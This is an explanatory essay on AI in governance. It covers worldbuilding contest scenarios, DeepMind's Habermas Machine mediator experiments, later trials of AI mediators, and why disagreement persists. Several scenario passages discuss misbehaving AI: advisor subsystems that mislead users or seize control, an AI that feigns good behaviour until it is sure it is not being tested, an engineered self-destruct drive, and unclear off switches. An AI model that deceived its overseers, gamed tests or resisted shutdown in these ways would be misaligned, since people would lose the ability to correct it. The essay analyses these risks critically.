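"Computing Counsel", one of the third-place winners, centres on personal AI advisors. Mark L, a machine learning expert, created it with a biological anthropologist and a mechanical engineer. By 2045 everyone in this world has a group of AI advisors. The advisors could do most intellectual work without people, but their makers designed them to gather around a person and pursue that person's aims.

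The advisors began as advertising filters. When a user needs trousers, her filter queries other people's filters to find out how satisfied similar buyers were, without learning who they are, and estimates how likely she is to be satisfied. Advertisements stop making money because no human sees them, which ends the internet they funded. The user asks her AI for information instead of visiting a website, and it writes a page for her alone. Somebody would still have to pay for the reporting and research behind that page.

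The method works better for buying trousers than for politics. A buyer finds out within days whether her trousers fit, and her filter can pass this on. Political filters would have much less to learn from, because voters never see what the losing candidate would have done. Riesen also raised the problem that readers cannot easily spot a mistake if everyone gets a different page and there is nothing to compare it with. Mark L said his team had not specifically addressed this and admitted that it was "not an easy problem to solve". He suggested giving different parts of the system competing incentives to be accurate, perhaps with one part acting as a sceptic and another as an enthusiast.

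Each advisor is what Mark L calls a parliament, a ring of simpler subsystems that compete to decide what it does next. He took the idea partly from the novel *Crystal Society*, in which the parts of one AI fight for control of it, and partly from clusters of cells in birds' brains. The advisors also watch each other and punish any that starts to grab resources or mislead its user. An advisor that expects punishment may behave well from the start, or even remove a subsystem that misleads it.

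Riesen asked what would stop one subsystem from taking over. Mark L suggested that each might tire after exerting itself, as a region of the brain does, and that running them on chips that cannot rewrite themselves and are hard to copy would help. He then called this "sort of a hand wave". A subsystem that became slightly smarter than the others might make them serve its own goals, and he told the Future of Life Institute that he had no good answer for how to prevent that. Having several advisors is a useful second check only if they do not all share the same fault.

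People can lose out even when every advisor is loyal. Mark L gives the example of a man who eats garlic at lunch. His friends' advisors each estimate a 1% chance of an unpleasant meeting and recommend seeing somebody else. If he has 100 friends, only about one of the meetings would have been unpleasant, but he misses all 100. Nobody voted to exclude him, and he may never learn why it happened. His own advisor might then encourage him to give up garlic. Mark L hopes that advisors would know people well enough to consider the rest of their personalities, which a single social credit score cannot do.

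He did not say who makes the advisors, but he thought it essential that companies keep competing. In his story, corporations lobby for a universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, as a way to take money from each other. A company that makes up 20% of the economy would contribute $20 of every $100 paid out, and might expect to get $40 back when people spend it. He conceded that the idea would fail if there were only one giant corporation.

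The early AIs in this world have a built-in urge to self-destruct, which the team named the death drive. People must keep counteracting it, so an AI that escapes their control destroys itself. Mark L warned several times that the death drive is a bad safety strategy. One of these AIs misjudges the boundaries of its own system and destroys others like it. By 2045 people see AIs as persons and the death drive as a tragedy, so it is much less clear whether a user may switch off her own advisor.

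### "Peace Through Prophecy"

Wagner's entry, created with the writer Holly Oatley and the artist Diana Gurvich, is more about institutions than advisors. In *Here are the finalists from FLI's $100K Worldbuilding Contest*, Wagner explains that governments in this imagined world use liquid democracy, prediction markets and AI research tools to make wiser decisions. Other countries copy the reforms to grow as fast as their rivals.

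In a prediction market, people trade shares in an outcome. If a share pays $1 when a candidate wins and costs 40 cents today, the price implies that the candidate has about a 40% chance of winning. A trader who believes the chance is 60% expects to make 20 cents a share, and buying shares pushes the price towards 60 cents.

In the story, the United States uses these markets to make laws. Congress chooses a weighted index of things people want, such as life expectancy, social trust and national income, and no longer passes laws directly. Traders bet on whether a proposed law would raise or lower the index. If the forecast is favorable, the law takes effect automatically, provided it is easy to understand and respects basic rights. The economist Robin Hanson had earlier proposed a similar system, called futarchy.

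Much of the political argument is then about how to weight the items in the index. Suppose the index contains only income and trust, and traders correctly expect a law to raise income by 2% and lower trust by 1%. If Congress weights them equally, the index rises by 0.5% and the law passes. If it gives trust 80% of the weight, the index falls by 0.4% and the law fails. The forecast is the same in both cases, so a more accurate market would not resolve a disagreement about how much trust matters.

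The markets have some protection against manipulation, because a trader who pushes the price away from the truth will probably lose money to those who know better. But people with more money can also place larger bets. Wagner is interested in systems that fall somewhere between giving everyone an equal vote and letting people pay for influence. One is quadratic funding, which uses taxes to top up donations to local causes. In its simplest form, an organisation that receives donations *c*<sub>1</sub>, *c*<sub>2</sub> and so on ends up with:

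Total = (√*c*<sub>1</sub> + √*c*<sub>2</sub> + …)²

If 100 people each give a library $1, it gets 100², or $10,000, but if one person gives it $100, it gets only $100. This formula rewards broad support, but one donor posing as 100 people would also bring in $10,000. The system therefore needs a reliable way to check identities, which matters more once AI can produce convincing fake people.

Citizens who dislike the result can move. The story has "affinity cities", which people form around a shared interest or way of life, and some experimental cities with their own laws. Riesen wondered about a child who hates the water but grows up in a town devoted to surfing. The authors accepted that family ties might keep people in places that don't suit them, as could also happen in Banks's Culture.

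A near-disaster in 2038 raises the question of who can stop the AI. Military AI systems in the South China Sea misread each other's signals, and for about a day the United States and China each believe that the other is invading. The contest's rules ban major wars, and the scare stops just short of one. Two years later, an international agreement merges the leading AI projects into one research programme, controls the supply of chips and suppresses dangerous work elsewhere. People can still use very capable AI online, but the most advanced systems stay in secure laboratories, so governments can stop them if they act together. Wagner told the Future of Life Institute that parts of this arrangement were almost totalitarian.

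Riesen also asked what would happen if voters used their new powers to shut AI down. The authors replied that people would need to see AI as an extension of their own abilities, like a prosthetic, and that somebody would have to convey this to them. Seeing AI this way might prevent such a vote, but the reply does not settle whether governments would obey one. Wagner said he was writing from "a position of doubt", since he was excited about prediction markets and affinity cities but thought they still had many problems.

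### "Core Central"

Most of the contest's AI advisors serve one person, but "Core Central" has a single AGI that helps to run the whole world. Seven researchers from two Cambridge centres that study AI and catastrophic risks wrote it. *FLI Worldbuilding Contest* (2022), from the university's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), reports that they won a second prize. Team member John Burden told CSER that the main system, also called Core Central, delegates work to regional cores and to specialised ones for tasks such as health care and education. The team compared the design to an octopus, whose arms contain much of its nervous system.

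No country has to join, but those that do become better off and others follow, until by 2043 every government uses the system. In 2045 the world is about to vote on forming a single government, which Burden compared to the European Union becoming a federation after its economies had already grown together. By the time of the vote, a "no" might change very little, which is one way advice can turn into rule. In the institute's *Imagine* episode on a centralised world, Burden said he was still unsure how he felt about this part of the story.

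The world has only one AGI, alongside simpler AI, because Burden thinks two AGIs with slightly different aims might fight, even if both meant well. Core Central collects a great deal of data, but the authors argue that it has no reason to sell people anything. Burden would protect personal data with methods such as differential privacy, which adds random noise to results so that they reveal very little about any one person. People could probably opt out, but he admits that those who opted in might get more benefits, which would put pressure on others to join.

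To catch dangerous behaviour, the team invented intent analysis, which examines how the AI plans to reach a goal as well as the goal itself. Burden described a fictional AI that enforces music copyright by erasing unlicensed songs from people's memories. Its goal of protecting musicians sounds harmless, so checking the goal alone would miss the danger. But nobody knows how to build reliable intent analysis, and Burden warned that an AI might deceive itself, or pretend to behave until it was sure nobody was testing it.

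An organisation made up of 10,000 people and many parts of the AI watches for cores that stop following human aims. Burden thought that Core Central would treat such a core like a cancer and remove it. He also pointed out that the organisation can keep a well-designed system on course but cannot make up for a bad initial design. It is not clear that anyone could switch off Core Central itself, especially once every government relied on it.

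Judging laws by their measured effects also runs into Goodhart's law, which says that a measure becomes less useful once someone tries to maximise it. Burden hoped to avoid this by using very many measures. That would help if different measures had different flaws, but it would not help with things that nobody can measure, such as whether people find their lives fulfilling. Wagner's index has the same weakness.

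The authors were least sure about dissent. Some people in the story want independent local AIs, even less intelligent ones. Burden said that ideally somebody would fix whatever caused this desire, but that no system can please everyone, and he left the problem to the future. He also imagined Core Central nudging society towards choices that were unpopular at first but better in the long run. If the system treats opposition as something to fix, a minority may find it hard to tell whether anyone is considering its objections. Burden's colleague Henry Shevlin expected religious and political conflicts to continue, and thought the need to handle them better was part of the case for centralising.

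### Government by lot and other designs

"AI for the People", another third-place winner, replaces elections in the United States and Britain with random selection. The writer Chi Rainer Bornfree created it with Occupy Wall Street co-founder Micah White and illustrator J. R. Harris. In the Future of Life Institute's *Imagine A World* episode on the entry, Riesen suggested that AI could select the information that panels receive. Bornfree agreed, as long as it made up fewer facts than the chatbots of the time. Even without a vote, an AI that selected this information would have considerable influence over a panel.

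A randomly chosen panel includes minorities in the right proportion on average, but a small panel can easily include none. If a group makes up 5% of the population, a panel of 12 will have no members from it about 54% of the time (0.95<sup>12</sup>). With a panel of 100, this happens less than 1% of the time.

The main AI servers in this world are in orbit, on the model of the International Space Station, so that no country hosts them. They communicate with implants in people's brains. Bornfree thinks an AI with a stake in a living body would want to keep the planet habitable, and is willing to consider giving up some cherished ideas about free will for better cooperation. It is unclear who could turn the servers off.

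"Cities of Orare" won a separate contest held by Foresight Institute, a nonprofit that promotes emerging technologies. The institute's *Existential Hope Worldbuilding* describes a 2045 in which AI-powered prediction markets spread across Africa and then the world, improving policy, health and the distribution of wealth. Its summary covers the benefits but does not explain who runs the markets, how they resist traders who try to buy a result, what losers can do, or who could shut the markets down.

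Not every contest world assumed that people would come to agree. According to the Future of Life Institute, AI in "Hall of Mirrors" improves medicine and daily life but splits society into media bubbles with irreconcilable views. Wagner recommended the entry for its pessimism and realism about human motives.

| World | Who supplies the AI | Protection from manipulation | People who lose out | Who can switch it off |
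|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Computing Counsel" | Makers not named, with companies still competing | Advisors check each other and compare experiences | Other people's advisors may avoid them | Early AIs shut themselves down, but later ones count as persons |
| "Peace Through Prophecy" | Companies at first, then an international programme for the most advanced AI | Traders lose money on bad forecasts | They can move to another community | Governments acting together |
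| "Core Central" | One worldwide system | People and AIs inspect its plans | They can withhold data but still live under the system | Core Central can remove a branch, but control over the centre is unclear |
| "AI for the People" | Shared servers in orbit | Panels hear evidence and many points of view | Their share of seats is fair on average | Unclear |

"Peace Through Prophecy" has the clearest off switch, but governments get it by taking control of the most powerful AI. The advisors in "Computing Counsel" are much closer to their users, which also makes it harder for anyone else to stop a dangerous one.

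### Essays and scenarios since 2024

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, is more cautious about politics than most of the contest's winners. In his October 2024 essay "Machines of Loving Grace", he is confident that AI will improve health but sees no strong reason to think it will favour democracy, since it can help either side in a conflict. He wants democracies to gain a lead in powerful AI, partly by limiting their rivals' access to chips, and then to offer a share of the benefits to countries that join them. He suggests that within democracies, AI could help citizens find common ground and claim the public services they are entitled to. He calls these ideas vague and possibly too utopian. Near the end he cites Banks's Culture as an example of a society whose values help it to win.

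By January 2026 Amodei was more worried about personal AI. His warning in "The Adolescence of Technology" would apply to a trusted advisor, because it concerned a much more powerful AI that was closely involved in people's lives for months or years. He wrote that such an AI could probably win many of them over to any ideology its controller chose.

Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, promised in July 2025 to bring "personal superintelligence" to everyone. He contrasted it with a central AI that would do all the valuable work while people lived on handouts. His vision is closer to "Computing Counsel" than to "Core Central", but the advisors in "Computing Counsel" destroy the advertising business, from which Meta makes nearly all its money.

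Foresight Institute's AI Pathways (2025), a pair of scenarios for 2035, questions the race to AGI that the contest took for granted. In one scenario, people develop powerful AI as tools for particular purposes and avoid building general systems that act on their own. In the other, many different groups develop technology and prioritise defences against its dangers. A tool is probably easier to stop than an independent agent, though people may come to depend on it just as much. With many suppliers, no single one can easily control everybody's advice, but stopping a dangerous system would require all of them to cooperate.

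### A goal or a design?

The usual defence of hopeful scenarios is that they set a goal. Oatley said that writing one made her think about what people should aim for. Wagner argued that a warning is less useful than a direction to move in. The modern world, he said, owes less to people who complained about the Spanish monarchy than to those who wondered what a congress might be like. He has also written that nobody should take the contest's entries as evidence that the problem of making AI safe will solve itself.

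Bornfree had another reason to write hopeful stories. If nearly every story about AI ends in disaster, a language model trained on those stories might come to predict disaster as the most likely next step. Bornfree raised this as a possibility but gave no evidence that it happens.

Hopeful scenarios can also draw in people who would not read a technical paper. Foresight Institute has a free course on imagining good futures with AI. Announcing it on the institute's behalf, elte described it as an accessible introduction to governance and safety questions, and admitted that it probably contained few new ideas for people who already knew about the risks.

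Getting people to act on a scenario is hard. Lara Mani, who brought the "Core Central" team together, studies exercises in which people act out future crises. She told the Future of Life Institute that governments often failed to adopt the many recommendations that came out of pandemic exercises before COVID-19. Those exercises dealt with a familiar danger and existing institutions, whereas a government adopting "Computing Counsel" would first need to find engineers who could stop one subsystem from taking over the rest.

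## Experiments with AI mediators since 2023

In October 2024, the same month Amodei suggested that AI could help citizens find common ground, a team at Google DeepMind published its attempt to build such a system. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker et al., 2024) describes a mediator called the Habermas Machine and experiments with 5,734 people in the United Kingdom. The team named it after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who argued that rational people would reach agreement if they deliberated under ideal conditions.

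Participants in these experiments each dealt privately with the software and never spoke to each other. The software filled the role of a human "caucus mediator", who meets each side separately and then proposes something they might all accept.

### From five opinions to one statement

A group usually had five members and spent about 15 minutes on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. The procedure had seven steps:

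1. Each member had five minutes to write an opinion, usually a position with a reason for it. The average length was 65 words.
2. A language model read the opinions and wrote 16 candidate statements for the group.
3. A reward model predicted how each member would rank the candidates.
4. The software counted the predicted rankings as if they were votes. By repeating steps 2 to 4, it produced several winning statements.
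5. The members ranked these statements themselves, and the software counted their real votes to choose one.
6. Each member wrote a private critique of the winner. The system used the critiques to write revised statements, and the members ranked those too.
7. The members chose between the original winner and the revised one.

Both models were versions of Chinchilla, an earlier DeepMind language model. The team fine-tuned the first on statements that previous groups had rated highly, and the reward model on previous participants' rankings. For each person, the reward model gives every statement a score *r*. The scores follow the Bradley-Terry model, a standard formula for turning scores into preferences:

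Chance of preferring A to B = 1 / (1 + *e*<sup>−(*r*<sub>A</sub> − *r*<sub>B</sub>)</sup>)

If statements A and B have equal scores, the predicted chance that a person prefers A is 50%. If A scores one point higher, the chance is 73%. The reward model is in effect a small digital twin of that person. It uses one paragraph she wrote about the voting age to predict what she would think of statements she has not seen.

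This prediction step seems to matter more than the quality of the writing. In their later assessment, Tessler and colleagues attribute most of the statements' support to the simulated election. They also report that their small, specially trained reward model outperformed a much larger general-purpose model.

### The Schulze method

The software counts both the predicted and the real votes with the Schulze method, which compares the candidates in pairs. A candidate that beats every other by a majority wins. Patty and Penn (2015), in *Debates Surrounding Social Choice*, call it a Condorcet winner.

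Sometimes the majorities form a cycle, as they did among the 100 voters on campaign finance. The Schulze method then also counts indirect victories, each only as strong as the smallest majority in its chain. The ban beat city choice with 67 votes, and city choice beat the statewide programme with 68, so the ban beats the statewide programme indirectly with a strength of 67. The statewide programme's direct victory over the ban has a strength of only 65, so the ban ranks higher. The ban also ranks above city choice, by 67 to 65, and wins.

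The method also handles near-duplicates, which a language model is likely to produce when asked for 16 statements. Suppose three of a group's five members like the same compromise but each prefers a different wording, while the other two favour a rival statement. If only first choices counted, the rival would win with two votes against one for each wording. Under the Schulze method, every version of the compromise beats the rival by three to two, so one of them wins.

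### The comparison with human mediators

The researchers formed 75 groups of six and randomly chose one member of each as mediator. The mediator read the others' opinions and wrote a statement, which the group compared with one from the Habermas Machine. Members preferred the machine's statement in 56% of comparisons and the human's in 44%. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) gives the 56% as a share of participants, which is incorrect because the same person could prefer the machine's statement on one question and the human's on another.

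The machine's statements were also longer, averaging 126 words against 105, and people tended to rate longer statements higher. Members still endorsed the machine's statements more strongly after the researchers adjusted for length. A separate panel of 155 judges found them clearer, more informative and less likely to reflect the writer's own opinion. The judges saw no significant difference in how fairly the statements summarised the group's opinions or whether they included the minority's view.

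The researchers trained the human mediators in this comparison to write group statements and offered them bonuses of up to about half their basic pay for writing the ones that groups preferred. But the mediators were not professionals, and this experiment had no critique stage in which they could improve a draft. An experienced mediator who could ask people questions might well have closed the gap of 12 percentage points.

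Tessler and colleagues reply that the machine's main attraction is its speed, rather than its ability to outdo human mediators. It took seconds to write a statement, while people took several minutes, and the team hopes to use that speed in much larger groups. The experiments did not test whether the statements would be as good in groups of that size.

### Did groups become less divided?

To measure division, the team asked people before and after the session whether they agreed with a position such as "Taxes are too high". It then subtracted the smaller percentage from the larger. A group split three to two scores 20, a group split four to one scores 60, and a unanimous group scores 100.

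In the main experiments, which involved 1,692 people, the average score rose by about eight points. One person changing sides in a group of five moves the score by 40 points, so the rise equals about one person changing sides in every five discussions. In the first of the three main cohorts, the share of unanimous groups rose from 23% to 39%. After most discussions, people said their own view had not changed, but about 30% of the time they reported moving closer to the group.

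To test whether people had changed their views simply because they had read other opinions, the researchers had another 372 people read and rate each other's opinions without receiving a group statement. Division in these groups did not change.

The paper's summary describes this second arrangement as people exchanging views directly, but participants could not ask each other questions or answer objections. The experiment therefore shows that mediation had more effect than reading a few paragraphs, but not that it has more effect than talking. At America in One Room, where people did talk, the parties moved closer together on most of the issues that had divided them most sharply.

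The AI may not have been essential either. In an exploratory analysis, views converged in a similar way when a human mediator's statement beat the machine's. This suggests that the process of writing privately and receiving a shared statement is responsible for the benefit, whoever drafts the statement.

### What private mediation loses

An article in Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine, criticises the Habermas Machine team for not measuring whether participants came to respect, trust or understand each other. The Dallas poll recorded warmer feelings between the parties, but no comparable measurement exists for the Habermas Machine.

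In their later assessment, Tessler and colleagues accept that private mediation leaves little room for trust and empathy to develop, but argue that people may write more frankly if nobody else in the group will judge them. In surveys after the sessions, most participants felt they had influenced the outcome, and almost none felt unwanted pressure to adopt a particular view.

How much the loss matters probably depends on the task. Members of a tennis club can agree on the wording of a booking rule without becoming closer. But a town that adopts a housing plan will argue about it for years, and later compromises may be harder for people who never met while drafting it. Tessler and colleagues also warn that a policy people support in principle can fail in practice if those involved do not trust each other.

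### The weight of minority views

A mediator that maximises approval could score well by pleasing only the majority. To check for this, the team used a program that turns each text into a list of 768 numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. For each question, they drew a line between the lists for "I agree" and "I disagree", then measured where each opinion and group statement fell on it.

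In groups that disagreed, the minority made up 29% of members on average. Its opinions carried a weight of 29% in the first statements and 36% in the revised ones. The critiques seem to explain the increase. When a first draft leaned towards the majority, the minority objected, and the revision moved towards their view. People preferred the revised statement about two thirds of the time. In a further experiment, one version of the system revised its statements without seeing the critiques, and groups ranked those revisions lower. This makes it unlikely that people preferred the revised statements only because they had put more work into those statements.

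These weights call for some caution because the position of a person's text on the line matched her own rating of the issue only moderately well, with a correlation of 0.64, where 1 would be a perfect match. They also measure how far a statement leans, not whether it includes the minority's reasons. Although the statements gave extra weight to minorities, the majority grew in 29% to 32% of discussions and the minority in 20% to 26%.

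A general-purpose language model may represent minority views less well than the Habermas Machine does. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) finds that AI summaries of large deliberations tend to under-represent minority positions. In the Habermas Machine, participants' criticism raised the minority's weight, and a summary that people never get to criticise lacks that step.

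### The virtual citizens' assembly

Most participants came from an online recruitment platform, but the Sortition Foundation, a nonprofit that recruits members for citizens' assemblies, selected 200 others to match the UK population more closely by age, gender, ethnicity, region and socioeconomic status. These 200 met online in small groups for three one-hour sessions in April and May 2023, and division among them fell by about as much as it had among the other participants.

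All the groups discussed the same nine questions, so the researchers could see whether separate groups moved in the same direction. There was some evidence of this on five questions:

| Position | Support before | Support after |
|---|---|---|
| Reduce the number of people in prison | 60% | 75% |
| Make it easier for asylum seekers to enter | 39% | 51% |
| Encourage national pride | 42% | 57% |
| Raise the minimum wage | 77% | 85% |
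| Reach net zero emissions | 75% | 80% |

The evidence was strong for prisons and asylum and weaker for the other three. People had been taking sides on Brexit for years before the experiment, and their views on it did not change at all in the 15 minutes they were given. This counts against the assumption that better procedure will resolve most disagreement.

On asylum, support rose from well under half to just over half. If the assembly's vote had been binding, the process could have changed the result, so it matters whether the AI mediator swayed participants. The researchers found no significant link between the way a group's statements leaned and the way its members' views shifted. This suggests that the mediator did not sway them, but the test used only about 125 group discussions and could have missed a small effect.

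Calling this an assembly also overstates what happened. Irish citizens spent five weekends on abortion and heard from experts. The British participants covered nine subjects in three hours with no expert evidence. The machine did not check their facts, so if everyone in a group believed the same false claim, the statement could repeat it.

### Cohen and Kugelberg's letter

In May 2025, *Science* published a letter from the political philosophers Joshua Cohen and Henrik Kugelberg, who suspected that participants trusted the AI mediator because it seemed objective. According to MINT Research's *Letter in Science (2025)*, they argue that participants may trust it because they misunderstand the choices behind it, such as how it ranks statements and how its developers tuned the model. Pearce's *What if everybody argued at the same time?* quotes their warning that different voting procedures can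 produce very different collective choices from the same opinions.

Suppose, for example, that three members of a group of five rank statement A first, C second and B last, while the other two rank C first, B second and A last. A majority prefers A to each of the others, so A wins under the Schulze method, even though two people like it least. If the software instead gave two points for a first place and one for a second, C would win by seven points to six, and everybody would get their first or second choice. Both rules are reasonable, but a member who sees only the winning statement cannot know that somebody chose between them.

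Members rank the final statements themselves, but a simulated election first decides which statements they see, so they cannot vote for one it has eliminated. In their later assessment, Tessler and colleagues present the voting rule as a visible setting that organisers could change, for example to give minorities more weight. They also suggest showing people the reward model's predictions of their votes so that they can correct them. This would make the simulated count more accurate, but someone would still have to make the political choice of which voting rule to use.

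Researchers could test Cohen and Kugelberg's suspicion fairly easily by showing everyone the same statement and telling half of them that a person wrote it and half that an AI did. If approval depended on the label, some of the AI's lead over human mediators might be due to how people see AI.

*Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* summarises Palomo Hernández's argument that the machine's training data and the goal it optimises also reflect a view of what deliberation is for. The same review describes the critic Volpe's objection that Habermas himself never thought deliberation should be organised to produce consensus.

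### What the developers claim now

Tessler and colleagues first presented their later assessment at a workshop in April 2025 and released it as a paper in January 2026. They still hold that the machine helps small groups find common ground quickly while representing majorities and minorities fairly. To show why speed matters, they describe the revision of the American rules for allocating donor kidneys, in which patients, doctors and other experts took 20 years to reach a widely praised result.

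Language models can now process thousands of opinions at once, which reduces the technical obstacles to mediating larger groups, but nobody has yet tested the plan to combine 100 tables of ten people. The reward model may not work equally well for everyone. It may be less accurate for people who write in non-standard English, and people over 65 were under-represented in its training data.

They also point out that the machine treats all opinions and critiques as sincere. Since critiques from a minority move the revised statement towards the minority's view, a member might gain by sounding more opposed than she is. Paid participants in an experiment have little reason to try this, but a property developer or a party activist might. Tessler and colleagues list as an open question whether people would act in good faith if the political stakes were real.

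They want the machine's statements to be proposals that people criticise, revise and then accept or reject, not binding policy. They suggest that a human facilitator could edit its drafts before a group sees them. They consider universities, school boards and neighbourhood associations among the most practical early settings.

### Later trials of other systems

The virtual assembly replicated the main findings with new participants, but the same team ran it. Other researchers have mostly tested different systems on different tasks, so their trials provide more evidence about AI mediation in general than about the Habermas Machine.

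The clearest benefit was on a task with a correct answer. In *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (2026), 52 of 92 groups (57%) reached the correct decision with a language model as facilitator, compared with 15 of 46 (33%) without help. Accuracy did not depend on whether the model worked with individual members or with the group. The size of the benefit is uncertain. If the true rate for unaided groups is 33%, the results are compatible with a rate of about 38% to 73% for groups with AI help. The unaided groups had no facilitator at all, so a human facilitator might have helped as much.

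People's satisfaction with an AI facilitator is a poor guide to whether it helps, according to *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (2026), which studies groups dividing money between charities while an AI facilitates live. In its review of earlier work, the paper notes that participants may rate an AI's interventions highly, but that comparisons with human facilitators mostly used single remarks or tightly controlled exchanges. The main evidence for the Habermas Machine is also a kind of approval rating, although approval matters more there because the aim was to write text the group would endorse.

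*AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes* (2026) tested human and AI mediators in simulated disputes. Before each dispute, participants divided 100 points among the issues to show what mattered most to them, and could then earn a bonus for winning on those issues. The mediators saw these priorities and decided after every message whether to step in. When participants gave their priorities again afterwards, the two sets of answers had an average correlation of only 0.58. A mediator that relies on what people said at the start may therefore be working towards something they no longer want.

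Some trials gave the AI a narrower job. *Automated Mediator for Human Negotiation* (2026) had 38 students prepare for an imaginary argument with a roommate by talking to either an AI or a human mediator for about ten minutes. A study this small could detect only a large difference between the two. *The Empty Chair* (Fulay and Roy, 2025) used a language model to speak for absent groups in a 19-person student assembly on campus sustainability at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Participants said the model raised points they had not considered, but they found some of its contributions too general and worried about relying on it to understand other people.

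There is little evidence on how long any of these effects last. The Habermas Machine experiments measured opinions immediately after the session. *Facilitating the Integration of LLMs Into Online Experiments With Simple Chat* (2025) describes an experiment by Walter in which people talked to a chatbot for six minutes about a polarised American issue. A version that argued for more moderate views reduced polarisation, and the effect was weaker but still present a month later. However, this chatbot was persuading people one-to-one from a prepared list of arguments, whereas a neutral mediator should not steer people towards a view its designers chose in advance.

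### Trials with public bodies

*Keeping the human in the (Waves) loop*, by the British think tank Demos, describes its trial of AI-assisted deliberation with Camden Council in London, part of a €1 million project. More than 1,200 residents said what would matter most to them if they or a relative needed care. Then 41 of them, chosen at random to reflect the borough's population, discussed adult social care in three online sessions. The organisers planned to take the group's ideas back to the wider public and then return to the 41 for final conclusions.

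Unlike the users of the Habermas Machine, these residents talked to each other. Part of the discussion was audio only, in case people found it easier to speak when nobody could see them. Removing video did not seem to make much difference, and several participants would have preferred to see each other. Demos concluded that video helps people form relationships, which it considers central to good deliberation.

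Governments mostly use AI for simpler jobs than mediating between people who disagree. These jobs are much closer to what Jigsaw's software did in Kentucky. Bertelsmann Stiftung's *Policy brief analyses 50 global AI citizen participation initiatives* (2026) covers examples from 22 countries. The most common uses were sorting and summarising comments, answering questions from the public, and translating. In Cambridge, England, an AI tool roughly halved the time needed to analyse responses to a consultation.

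### Would people take part?

Everyone in the DeepMind experiments had already agreed to take part. For *Artificial Intelligence in Deliberation*, Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2025) instead surveyed people who had not signed up for a discussion. They recruited 1,850 people in Germany in February 2025, using quotas to match the adult population. Each person read descriptions of six tasks involved in running a public discussion, such as summarising comments or checking facts. The researchers randomly assigned three of the tasks to an AI and three to a human, then asked how interested the person would be in joining.

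People were less interested when an AI did the work, and they expected the discussion to be of lower quality. The average effect on interest was small, about 15% of the typical spread in people's answers. Respondents did not particularly object to AI fact-checking, but they disliked the idea of AI summarising, organising or combining opinions. Researchers consider AI most promising for those tasks, which make up most of what the Habermas Machine does.

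The reluctance was also uneven. People who thought AI would benefit society were about as willing to join an AI-run discussion as a human-run one, while people who worried about its risks were much less willing. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch call this a new divide because it does not follow the familiar gaps in education and income. Suppose half the public is sceptical of AI, and 5% of sceptics accept an invitation, compared with 10% of everyone else. Sceptics would then be only a third of the participants, even if the group matched the population by age, sex and region. Organisers could correct for this if they knew to ask about attitudes to AI and recruited accordingly.

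The respondents had only read descriptions, and people who try an AI mediator may come to like it, as many of DeepMind's participants did. But Jungherr and Rauchfleisch point out that most people will have to decide whether to join before they have tried one. The Carnegie Endowment (2026), an American think tank, expects the democratic gains from AI to remain "partial, fragile, and unevenly distributed" unless somebody deals with human problems like this.

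### Imagined futures and actual tests

The worlds in the scenario contests depend on AI-run politics working for whole countries, on decisions that people must live with. Researchers have tested something much smaller:

| | Hopeful expectation | What researchers tested |
|---|---|---|
| Scale | A city, a country or the whole world deliberates together | The Habermas Machine combined the views of up to five people at a time. In Camden more than 1,200 people answered a question, but 41 deliberated |
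| Binding force | The agreed text becomes law or policy | The Habermas Machine's statements had no official force. Camden Council took part in its trial but had not promised to adopt the results in advance, as far as the published account goes |
| Lasting change | Old divisions fade for good | DeepMind measured opinions straight after the session. In Walter's one-to-one chats, the effect had weakened after a month |
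| High stakes | People accept results that cost them money, rights or power | Paid participants discussed real issues but lost nothing if the result went against them. In the simulated disputes, they could earn a bonus |

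## Disagreement that remains after deliberation

The Habermas Machine did not change British participants' views on Brexit. Whether better information and procedure can resolve a division like that depends on what people disagree about, which could be the facts, their interests, their values, or who should have a say. Information helps much more with some of these than with others.

### One road, four disagreements

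The Bloomfield Track runs through World Heritage rainforest in the far north of Australia. Its official purpose is to serve an isolated community, though tourists use it more. Dryzek and Niemeyer (2006), in *Reconciling Pluralism and Consensus as Political Ideals*, describe three groups in the argument over its future. Pragmatists put the community first and want to keep the road because they think it helps the community. Preservationists put the environment first and want to close the road because they think it harms the environment. Optimists also put the environment first, but they want to keep the road because they think tourism makes more people care about the forest.

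Optimists and Preservationists disagree mainly about facts. Studies of erosion and traffic could bring them closer, and an AI advisor could explain the results. But information can also break up an agreement. Suppose 12 people are divided equally among the three groups and favour keeping the road by eight to four. If good evidence convinces the Optimists that the road damages the forest, the 12 will favour closing it by eight to four, so they will be better informed but as divided as before.

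Some factual disputes last because people disagree about what counts as evidence. Dryzek and Niemeyer give the example of residents who report illness near a source of toxic pollution. Statistical studies have a high standard of proof and usually fail to confirm these reports, but the residents trust what they have seen. More data may do little to settle such a dispute if only one side trusts that kind of data.

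People can agree on all the facts and still have conflicting interests. If everyone accepted that closing the road would protect the forest and cost a local tour operator half her income, she would still have a good reason to object. Information about who loses and by how much can make it easier to work out fair compensation, but it cannot make the people who benefit willing to pay.

Pragmatists and Preservationists differ in their values, or at least in how they rank them. Psychological research that Dryzek and Niemeyer cite suggests that most people share the same basic values but disagree about which should come first. Nobody in their own study of the road was hostile to either the environment or the community, and after deliberating, participants thought the two were easier to reconcile than they had assumed. Deliberation can help in this way when a conflict of values is partly a misunderstanding.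 But if protecting the forest does make life harder for the residents, people can't determine how much hardship is acceptable just by learning more facts about the road.

People can also disagree about who should decide. The residents have the most to lose, but Australian taxpayers may have to pay for the road, and the forest's World Heritage status implies that it matters to people in other countries. Knowing whom the road affects doesn't settle which of them deserve a vote, and a vote on that question would require somebody to choose the voters first.

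A citizens' jury of 12 people discussed five options for a road, from closing it to sealing its surface. At the start, no option was the first choice of more than four jurors. By the end, seven wanted to close the road, an option at one end of the range rather than a compromise, and the other five still preferred something else. The jurors had become more doubtful that the road gave the community much useful access, and more inclined to believe that keeping it in any form would open new areas to development. One small jury is weak evidence, but discussing the facts seems to have changed opinions considerably without producing unanimity.

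### How much agreement can reasons produce?

Jürgen Habermas, the philosopher after whom DeepMind named its mediator, argues in *Between Facts and Norms* that a law is legitimate only if it "can meet with the assent of all citizens" in a properly organised debate. In such a debate, anyone may speak, question a claim, or challenge the agenda and the rules, and nobody may use threats. Habermas expects that people will then have to give reasons others could accept. An argument that serves only one group should fail to persuade the rest, so the proposals that survive should be in everyone's interest.

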